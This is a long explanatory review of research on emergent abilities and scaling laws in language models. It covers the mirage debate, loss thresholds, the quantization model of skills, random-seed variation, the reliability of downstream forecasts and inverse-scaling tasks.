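For the third test, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network correctly classified every image in a set of up to five. These experiments prove that scoring alone can create a jump, but they can't show that it created the ones in language models.

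In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments don't support such a broad forecast, since they mostly concern the shape of curves for models that already existed.

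### Whether partial credit matters

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people want exactly correct answers for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares sudden gains in measured AI ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether anything important happens at one meter.

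On long tasks, a model's usefulness often jumps along with its score. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing k steps is p^k, and the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in accuracy on single steps can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. A person who delegates work to the model would be right to find it far more useful, even though the formula explains the change.

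Wei accepted that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The 2022 paper had already shown that loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but nobody had been able to use this to forecast when the scores would rise. Hu and colleagues' predictions are evidence of the kind Wei asked for, though only at small scale.

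Wei also gives two examples to support the 2022 paper's point that a finer score doesn't always remove the jump. In one, a BIG-Bench task that asks models to transliterate text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink. In the other, several metrics that award partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size. These examples are a more serious problem for Schaeffer and colleagues than the argument about what users want, because they lack the smooth improvement that Schaeffer's explanation relies on.

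On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. All-or-nothing scoring can't produce this from a steadily rising p, since p^k always rises when p does. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found such reversals within tests that look flat overall. As models grow, their performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while on easy questions it rises, falls, and then rises again. Because the tests mix both kinds of question, the two patterns initially cancel out and the average stays flat. It starts to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions recovers.

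### Abilities that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the scoring explanation by plotting performance against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them at regular intervals during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. On 12 tasks, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

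On eight of the tasks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then performance climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The format of the questions doesn't explain the difference, since one of the eight tasks also used multiple-choice exam questions, but supplied a passage containing the information needed to answer them.

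Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exam sets with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement didn't reflect any knowledge of the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though it knows no more about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 requires some knowledge, and models did not achieve one until their loss passed the threshold.

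Du and colleagues apply the same criticism to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curve would show small models getting better at guessing, followed by one model that could do the task.

This is good evidence that some abilities begin at a threshold even on a continuous metric, but it has limits. Du and colleagues didn't rescore the mathematical word problems, where answers take many steps and p^k should matter most. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Performance also climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold, so the curve shows a bend rather than a sudden rise. Still, a forecaster who had only models with losses above the threshold would see a flat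 line and couldn't extrapolate the later improvement from it.

Schaeffer and both co-authors of the 2023 paper later found a further problem with continuous metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, about 90% of questions on one science benchmark had a correlation with compute above 0.75. The share fell to 40% when the score considered only the options on offer. Switching to the Brier score made almost no difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the share further.

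The reason is that a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. On a question with four options, suppose a model gives the correct one a probability of 40%. If it splits the remaining 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster who knows only how the probability of the correct answer changes with scale can't tell whether the model will answer correctly. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting. The later result shows that a continuous metric isn't enough for multiple-choice tests.

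*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that jumps can also remain under continuous metrics when researchers compare training runs that differ only in their random seed.

### When tokens are not independent

The formula p^k assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this is untrue and use it as an approximation. The approximation error can be large. With ten tokens and p = 0.9, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect answer. If the model always got either all the tokens right or all of them wrong, the chance would be 90%. In that extreme case, the exact score would equal p, and scoring whole answers would create no extra jump.

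*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most of the risk of error in a long text lies in a small number of key tokens, which determine whether the rest makes sense. The number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, so the chance of success falls much less than p^k predicts. Models also routinely correct themselves. The formula is therefore most convincing for short, rigid answers such as sums, and least convincing for long reasoning.

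Hu and colleagues found another mismatch when they tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples. They proved that if success on each step of a multi-step task follows their scaling formula, success on the whole task should grow more slowly than the formula predicts as the hardest step becomes the bottleneck. On five of the tasks it grew faster, though the tests had only 20 questions each. The smallest models never succeeded on the other three, even with 100,000 attempts. The curves were still smooth, so better measurement removed the apparent break, but the improvement did not follow the formula.

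### Smoothness seen afterwards

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a curve can look smooth once researchers choose a suitable metric. To forecast an ability, though, researchers would have to choose the task and the metric before the ability appears, find a trend in models that mostly fail, and work out what the trend implies for exact answers. For addition, they could easily choose token edit distance in advance, because the digits of a correct sum are known.

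Choosing a metric after seeing the results also makes it easier to find the pattern one is looking for. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so some combinations will show a jump by chance. (They estimate about a million combinations, but these figures multiply to about 88,000.) The same warning applies to smooth curves, since a researcher with 40 metrics to choose from has a good chance of finding one that makes any given improvement look gradual.

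Barak argues in an essay that people may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. A researcher can count the correct digits in a model's answer to a sum, even if no model can yet get the whole sum right. But nobody has the correct answer to an open problem in mathematics, and the steps that deserve partial credit may become clear only when there is a proof.

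## The view that models learn separate skills suddenly

If a model learns each of many small skills suddenly, but at different times, its average performance across them can still improve smoothly. This is the reverse of the scoring argument, in which the parts of a task improve smoothly and the whole seems to jump.

### How many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave this idea its best-known form. They suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate facts and procedures, which they call quanta, by analogy with the packets of energy in physics. The argument needs three assumptions:

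- A model either has a skill or lacks it, with nothing in between.
- Models learn the most frequently useful skills first.
- The frequencies follow a power law, so a model needs a few skills constantly and a huge number only rarely.

To derive a scaling law from this, rank the skills from the most used to the least used, and suppose that each token requires exactly one of them. The share of tokens that require the k-th skill is

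p_k = k^(-(α+1)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that the loss on a token is L0 if the model has the skill and L0 + g if it doesn't. A model that has learned the first n skills pays the extra g only on tokens that require a later one, so its average loss is

L_n = L0 + g·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

When n is large, the sum of k^(-(α+1)) over all the later skills is close to the area under that curve from n onwards, which is n^(-α)/α. This gives

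L_n ≈ L0 + (g/(αZ))·n^(-α)

The reducible loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned. Its exponent is α rather than α+1 because the remaining loss is a sum over all the rarer, unlearned skills, and that sum shrinks more slowly than any single term.

For a numerical case, take α = 0.5, L0 = 0 and g = 1:

| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next skill |
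|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.00038 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.000012 |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.00000038 |

Once the number of learned skills, n, is large, the loss is roughly proportional to n^(-0.5), so a hundredfold increase in skills cuts it about tenfold. When the model learns its 101st skill, the average loss falls from 0.0764 to 0.0760, a change too small to notice on a graph, but the loss on tokens that require that skill falls from 1 to 0 all at once.

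Michaud and colleagues then relate the number of skills to model size and the amount of data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the reducible loss falls as N^(-α), so this α is the exponent for model size in the standard formula. For data, they assume that a skill must appear some minimum number of times in the training text before a model can learn it. The exponent for data is then β = α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α. With α = 0.5, for example, the 400th skill is eight times rarer than the 100th. Learning 400 skills instead of 100 therefore takes eight times as much text but only four times as many parameters, and it halves the reducible loss.

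Published exponents neither confirm nor refute the prediction that the exponent for parameters is larger than the one for data. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Most of the exponents that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured in 2019 fit the prediction, and Michaud and colleagues call the overall evidence too messy to decide. The assumptions also imply that the best model size grows with compute C as C^(1/(α+2)), a little more slowly than the square root of compute. That exponent is 0.48 if α is 0.083 and 0.43 if α is 1/3, and Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates ranged from 0.46 to 0.50.

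*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to cases where text is scarce, deriving a joint law for model size and unique text. Repeating text doesn't supply new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text.

### From an artificial task to real text

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task they had built to fit it. Solving a parity problem means determining whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. They made 500 of these problems, each using three randomly chosen bits out of 100, and marked every input to show which problem it belonged to. Some problems came up much more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. Parity is a good choice because knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer.

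The experiments used small networks, with 10 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law. On each problem, however, the loss stayed flat up to some scale and then dropped, and the networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training time, it predicted about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45 because the networks learned many of the problems faster than expected.

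So sudden learning of separate skills can produce a scaling law. This result doesn't show whether it does so in language, because the researchers put the separate skills and their frequencies into the data themselves.

For text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They call a token monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if it depends on many, borrowing the terms from genetics, where some inherited diseases depend on a single gene. If most tokens are polygenic, the loss on even one token can fall gradually while the model learns each skill suddenly.

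This saves the theory but makes it hard to test, because it now fits both sharp and gradual curves. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The Pythia models' losses also differ from those in the parity task. If every token needed one skill, losses would fall into two groups, one for tokens the model can handle and one for tokens it can't. Losses near zero were the most common, but the rest were spread out, and tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average.

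They also looked for the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts correctly and confidently, calculated how training on each one would change the model's parameters, and grouped tokens that called for similar changes. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law whose slope matches the scaling law. The loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083 (the seventh didn't fit the trend, and they left it out). That implies a slope of −1.08, but they measured −1.24.

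They consider this a rough success because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, but that is more than twice the exponent itself. Halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills if α is 0.083, but only 18 times as many if α is 0.24. When they tried the method on the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The groups are interesting examples of what a small model knows, but they don't confirm the power law.

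Another simplification is that skills are independent of each other, so only frequency determines the order in which models learn them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists later accounts in which skills build on each other. In some, learning one skill triggers learning the next, and in another, models master the components of a task before the whole. Such dependence could produce larger jumps than frequency alone, because a model that lacks one rare prerequisite for several common skills might acquire them all in quick succession once it learns that prerequisite. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a stable order across model families, which suggests that the order follows some rule.

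### Two groups of outcomes from one recipe

Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, so they pointed out that a sharp drop in loss on a token could be noise. They suggested training several models of each size with different seeds. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many models this way in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, though most were very small.

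In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. The models wrote their answers backwards and used hints marking each digit's position, a setup that earlier work had found makes longer sums possible. They trained 200 models of each size, varying only the random seed.

None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. In larger models, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. This split appeared suddenly, at three layers when Zhao, Qin and colleagues varied the network's depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied its width. (An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.) Further increases in size gradually raised both the share of runs that succeeded and the accuracy of the successful runs.

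They repeated the experiment with counting, using 250 seeds per size. They trained the models to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. Single-layer models never managed the longer sequences, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Among deeper models, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Accuracy among the runs that scored above 50% rose steadily with width, so the dip came entirely from fewer runs succeeding. Wu and Lo explained similar U-shaped curves by the mixture of easy and hard questions in a test. Chance differences between training runs are another possible cause.

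These tests counted only fully correct answers, and this all-or-nothing scoring could have created the two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously as a model improves, and still found the two groups.

They then used Qwen2.5, a family of openly released language models. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took models that were already trained, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random numbers for each setting (20 for some settings of the larger model).

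With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to 0%. With 10%, some stayed near 0% and the rest reached 25% or more. With over 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. Every version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored that well with only 10% MMLU questions.

A score of 0% is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, because the failing models hadn't learned to reply with one of the options. The models differed mainly in whether they had learned the multiple-choice format, not in their knowledge of the subjects, and few people would call learning that format a striking new ability. But the division also appeared on a continuous metric, the models' loss on MMLU answers, which formed separate clusters. A statistical test rejected a single cluster at the 10% setting (p < 0.001). The models' loss on ordinary training text had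 a smooth distribution with one peak.

These runs are also less independent than they sound, because they share almost everything the original model had learned and differ only in how they relearned the last part. The experiment shows that chance can determine which side of a divide a real language model ends up on, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

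A test of grammar avoids this weakness, though again with small models. English speakers turn "The dog that can't swim does bark" into the question "Does the dog that can't swim bark?" by moving the main verb's auxiliary. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives nonsense here but works for many other sentences. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 models from scratch on artificial English in which every question fitted both rules. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100% but some scored 0%, so greater size made the models more consistent but not always correct.

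### Why one run per size looks like a jump

Suppose a developer trains models of five sizes, and on some task successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero. The chance of success rises evenly with size, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average scores over many runs at each size are 9%, 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%, which form a straight line.

With one run per size, each model scores either zero or 90%. There is a 57% chance that the results show a single jump from zero to 90% as size increases, and a 41% chance that they go up and down. In the remaining 2% of cases, all five models succeed or all five fail. A second developer who repeated the work could easily find the jump at a different size. Both would probably conclude that the ability requires a certain scale, but in this example scale changes only the chance of learning it.

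Averaging a few runs helps, but reporting the most common result doesn't. The most common result is 0% accuracy when a run's chance of success is below one half and 90% accuracy when it is above, so it jumps at that point even with thousands of runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found this in the addition experiment, where the most common accuracy rose abruptly and the average rose more smoothly. The abrupt rise came at a larger model size than the first successful runs, so a researcher with one run per size would have overestimated how large a model has to be.

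They also looked for extreme cases among the 250 counting seeds. With one seed, accuracy jumped as the models grew, and with another it improved in nearly a straight line. (A shared seed number has no real meaning across different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of separate draws.)

Most published results for large models come from one run per size. GPT-3's sharp rise on three-digit addition rests on two models, and nobody knows how a second 13-billion-parameter version would have done, so the sharpness of the published curve is poor evidence of a threshold in size. Luck could explain the rise, but so could a smooth improvement on each digit. Predicting a large model's performance on such a task would require forecasting both the chance that the run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

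### What changes inside the model

Full training runs with different seeds are now available for somewhat larger models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia series, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used the saved checkpoints from these runs to find when each model acquired an ability.

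They tested four simple abilities: copying a string that appeared earlier in the text, completing a word that the model had already seen, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something. Each test was a single piece of text with one correct next token. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

Models of the same size learned the same ability at very different times. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded more often and, on average, earlier. Most models with about 160 million parameters or fewer failed the harder test about two people.

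The probability of the correct token was usually very small until one checkpoint and much higher at the next. Checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. Baherwani and colleagues take the result as evidence against the scoring explanation, because probability is a continuous metric. It is good evidence, but not conclusive. When a probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it is still very small, but the loss on that token has halved. Gradual progress of this kind could come before the visible jump.

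Their more original finding is about what causes the jump. For every token, each attention head distributes weights over the earlier tokens, and these weights control how much information the model takes from each. The weights form an attention map. Before the jump in the copying test, two important heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterward, one put its weight on the token just before the current one, and the other on the place in the earlier string that the model had to copy.

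Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these maps were what the earlier model lacked. They copied one head's attention map from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the checkpoint before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. They did this separately for every head, then selected the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token. Copying those 16 maps together recovered most of the jump, but no single head accounted for it.

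This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the attention maps and the ability appeared. But they chose the heads by their effect on the same piece of text, and the earlier checkpoint was usually only 1,000 steps behind. By then the model had presumably learned most of what it needed and lacked only the attention maps.

The use of single examples is a bigger limitation. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings for the copying task, the same model learned to copy different strings at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for different strings overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% by chance, so the strings relied on only some of the same heads. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy separately from when to copy. Either way, the average score over many strings would rise more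 gradually than the probability on any one of them, so the sudden change is in something narrower than what people usually mean by an ability.

### Why some patterns take so long to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention map for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also made two artificial tasks with a known one. In one, a model reads a row of random bits and predicts a second row, where each new bit is the parity of a few particular bits in the first row. With 16 bits in the row and three bits per parity, a one-layer model's total loss fell in steps, each occurring when the model learned to predict another of the new bits. In the step they examined most closely, two attention heads went from spreading their weight nearly evenly to focusing it on the correct three bits.

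The order of the steps varied with the seed. This is consistent with the quantization model. Every example contains all the new bits, so they are equally frequent and the theory does not predict which is learned first.

The difficulty depended on the length of the row and on how many of its bits mattered. With 8 bits, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, patterns that used about half the bits were hardest. With 32, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each parity used one bit or all of them. The number of possible patterns may be part of the reason. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 out of 32.

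Length also mattered when the pattern was simple. In the other task, a model predicts rows of colored cells, and each cell depends only on three neighboring cells in the row above. The model has to work out from the earlier rows which of 256 rules applies. The loss fell smoothly when rows were short. As rows got longer, it stayed flat for more steps before falling abruptly, and no model made any progress in 10,000 steps with 512 cells per row. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias that pushed the attention heads toward the correct cells, the models began to improve after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

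This may explain why larger models acquire abilities sooner. In both tasks, adding attention heads of the same size lowered the final loss, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Adding layers, which also makes a model larger, made the parity task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn what a one-layer model could. Replacing attention with MLP-Mixer, a design that combines positions differently, sped up learning on the parity task about tenfold but made the model worse at predicting colored cells.

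It is unclear how much of this applies to the abilities people care about. All the language models in these experiments have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tests are basic. The artificial tasks also use patterns tied to fixed positions, whereas a model copying a word from earlier in a text must find the place by its content.

### Sudden generalization after training seems finished

Grokking is a similar effect that people sometimes confuse with this one. Researchers at OpenAI named it in 2022, after training networks on small sets of arithmetic-like problems. A network first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After a long period with no apparent improvement, it began to solve the new problems too. The training loss drops suddenly in the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, whereas in grokking it is already low when performance on new examples suddenly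 improves. One proposed explanation is that weight decay slowly favors a general solution with smaller parameters over a memorized one, so the change behind the jump may be gradual. This resembles Gwern's guess about how a network learns to add. But grokking happens during training, usually over many passes through a small dataset, so it is not direct evidence of what happens when a developer trains a larger model on more text.

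### What the view concedes to the other two

Supporters of this view agree with Wei and colleagues that some abilities are truly absent and then present, and that larger models are more likely to have them. They also accept a minimum size in some cases, such as the one-layer networks that could never count beyond their training lengths. They don't accept that the size at which an ability first shows up in a published series is that minimum, or that only more computation could have produced it. Early training on artificial data, for instance, tended to make Pythia-style models learn to complete a repeated word sooner, without making them larger. (Baherwani and colleagues tried this with only four seeds, and it didn't consistently help with numbered lists.)

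Under the quantization model, new skills also seem less certain to come as a surprise than under the first view. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This is not yet a working method, because nobody has a reliable list of the skills or their frequencies.

People who hold this view accept Schaeffer and colleagues' points that averages over tokens, questions or training runs are usually smooth, and that a threshold metric can make gradual improvement look like a jump. They object that a continuous metric doesn't always remove the jump, as the two groups of addition models show, and that a smooth average can hide very different runs.

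The two views differ most over broad tests. If a test draws on many unrelated skills, the quantization model implies that performance should rise gradually, since a language model learns the skills at different times. A sudden rise requires the language model to learn something that most of the questions depend on. In MMLU, this could be the format, which every question shares. A model that hasn't learned the format can't show what it knows about any of the subjects, and it would be odd for a model to learn all the subjects at once.

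## The view that scaling laws are local fits and not general laws

Sceptics accept that loss has fallen along smooth curves in many experiments, but object to calling those curves laws. They argue that a fitted curve describes a particular series of models, trained on one collection of text with one set of methods. Nothing guarantees that the curve continues beyond those models, or that another laboratory would find the same one. For example, Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both fitted careful curves to transformer language models, but made contradictory recommendations about model size.

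The other complaint is that a scaling law for loss helps developers only if loss reliably predicts scores on tasks. Most of the evidence for the sceptical view concerns this link.

### From loss to test scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed a simple formula for the link:

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Err is the share of wrong answers, averaged over a set of tests, and L is the loss on held-out text. The researchers fit ε, k and γ to the data. When the loss is very high, the last term is close to zero and the error stays near ε. As the loss falls, the error drops below ε at an increasing rate. Accuracy is 1 − Err, so plotting it against e^(−γL) gives a straight line. If ε and k are both 1, accuracy equals e^(−γL). This is the formula from the scoring argument for an answer of γ tokens that must all be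 right.

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large text datasets. They used smaller models, trained with about a twentieth of the compute, to forecast how the 6.9-billion-parameter models would perform. The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
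|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The forecasts are impressive when averaged across tasks, but those for single tasks are often useless. If a model gets 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 80% would be either 54% or 6%. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But even the best average forecast, for RedPajama, went from being off by 0.05% to being off by 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit between loss and error.

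They had also selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. This is a sensible way to measure a trend, since guessing produces only noise, but it leaves out the tasks that small models can't yet do, where a forecast would be most valuable.

### Most single tasks do not follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues went back to all 46 tasks and plotted each one separately against loss. They sorted the results into six kinds of curve:

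- **Predictable:** performance closely follows a straight line after a transformation like the one above.
- **Inverse:** performance gets worse as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** performance changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** performance improves, but the points are widely scattered.
- **Trendless:** performance has no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** performance follows an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate.

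Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The other 28 fell into the remaining five groups. They come from well-known benchmarks, so this evidence suggests that a developer who assumed a straight line for a new task would be wrong more often than right.

However, the 39% figure describes only one set of models, so it is weak evidence of what share of all abilities is predictable. Most of the models had fewer than half a billion parameters. If a task is far too hard for them, their answers are no better than guesses, and the curve looks trendless or noisy regardless of how larger models would perform. This probably happened with some of the 28 tasks.

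Difficulty is only part of the explanation. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, passed Gadre and colleagues' check for above-chance performance, yet its curve changes direction. Models do improve on the breakthrough tasks, and a formula with the right shape might fit those results. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher could get a somewhat different count.

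### Small changes that alter the trend

Researchers comparing models trained on different text must measure loss on a common text, but they have no agreed way to choose it. Lourie and colleagues show that the choice can reverse the result. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring loss either on held-out text from C4 or on code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the two groups fall on the same curve when scores are plotted against loss on C4. When scores are plotted against loss on code, the C4 models seem much better, scoring higher even where their loss is worse. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models look better when plotted against loss on C4, but the C4 models look better when plotted against loss on code.

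Both plots show the same models and scores, and differ only in the horizontal axis. The likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little, so a RedPajama model predicts code well, which does little to improve its scores on tasks about everyday scenes. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing the models at equal compute instead of equal loss. But earlier studies had found a noisy relation between compute and task scores, which is partly why researchers turned to loss.

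Trends can also change from one laboratory to another. Lourie and colleagues took ten tasks that Gadre and colleagues had in common with DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained small models on many collections of text. They measured the loss of 200 saved DataDecide models on C4, so that both sets of results had the same horizontal axis. Three tasks showed clear differences:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
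|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Clean scaling law |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Improves | Improves, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

Some of the causes are mundane. Gadre and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options, and the DataDecide models' losses covered too narrow a range to show a trend on BoolQ. Lourie and colleagues excluded another of the ten tasks, the social reasoning test SIQA, because a version of the testing software had marked wrong answers as correct.

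These differences are in how researchers tested the models, and they don't show that the models learned differently. Two laboratories that ran their tests in exactly the same way might well find the same curve, but a developer who applies a published curve to a slightly different test can't be sure it will hold. Lourie and colleagues call scaling laws "investigator-specific" to some extent, and advise researchers to check for a trend in their own set-up before relying on it. They limit this conclusion to current practice, and point out that neural networks were also once notoriously hard to train, but training them became routine as people learned how.

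### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Tasks on which language models get worse as they grow are a more direct challenge to the idea that scale improves ability. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks, reported in *Inverse Scaling*. They tested the 99 entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with roughly 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Some of these models were private, so contestants couldn't tailor their examples to those models.

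Eleven entries won prizes, all in the lowest of three grades. The tasks were mostly easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. Larger models may repeat memorized text instead of following the prompt's instructions, or imitate bad reasoning in their training data. They may also answer an easier question than the one asked, or infer the wrong pattern from correct examples.

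A task called Hindsight Neglect illustrates the last of these. Suppose that someone has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5. The expected value is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 5 = −$89.50

so taking the bet is a mistake, even if the person happens to win. The task asks whether the decision was right, after showing the model several worked examples. In all of those, the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model could get every example right by looking only at the outcome. In the final question, the outcome and the expected value disagree.

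*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models generally started near chance on this task and fell below it at about 10^22 operations. One interpretation is that the smallest models learned no pattern, while the larger ones were capable enough to learn the shortcut. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the decline, because the contest scored models by their loss on the correct option, which is a continuous metric.

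Larger models then reversed the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows GPT-4 doing better on Hindsight Neglect than the smaller models whose performance had been falling with scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports the same reversal in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks. Adding a single demonstration to the prompt turned every inverse trend into a U-shaped or flat one. But McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 correcting a misspelling in a sentence it was supposed to repeat exactly. On another task, which requires the model to ignore instructions hidden in its input, performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

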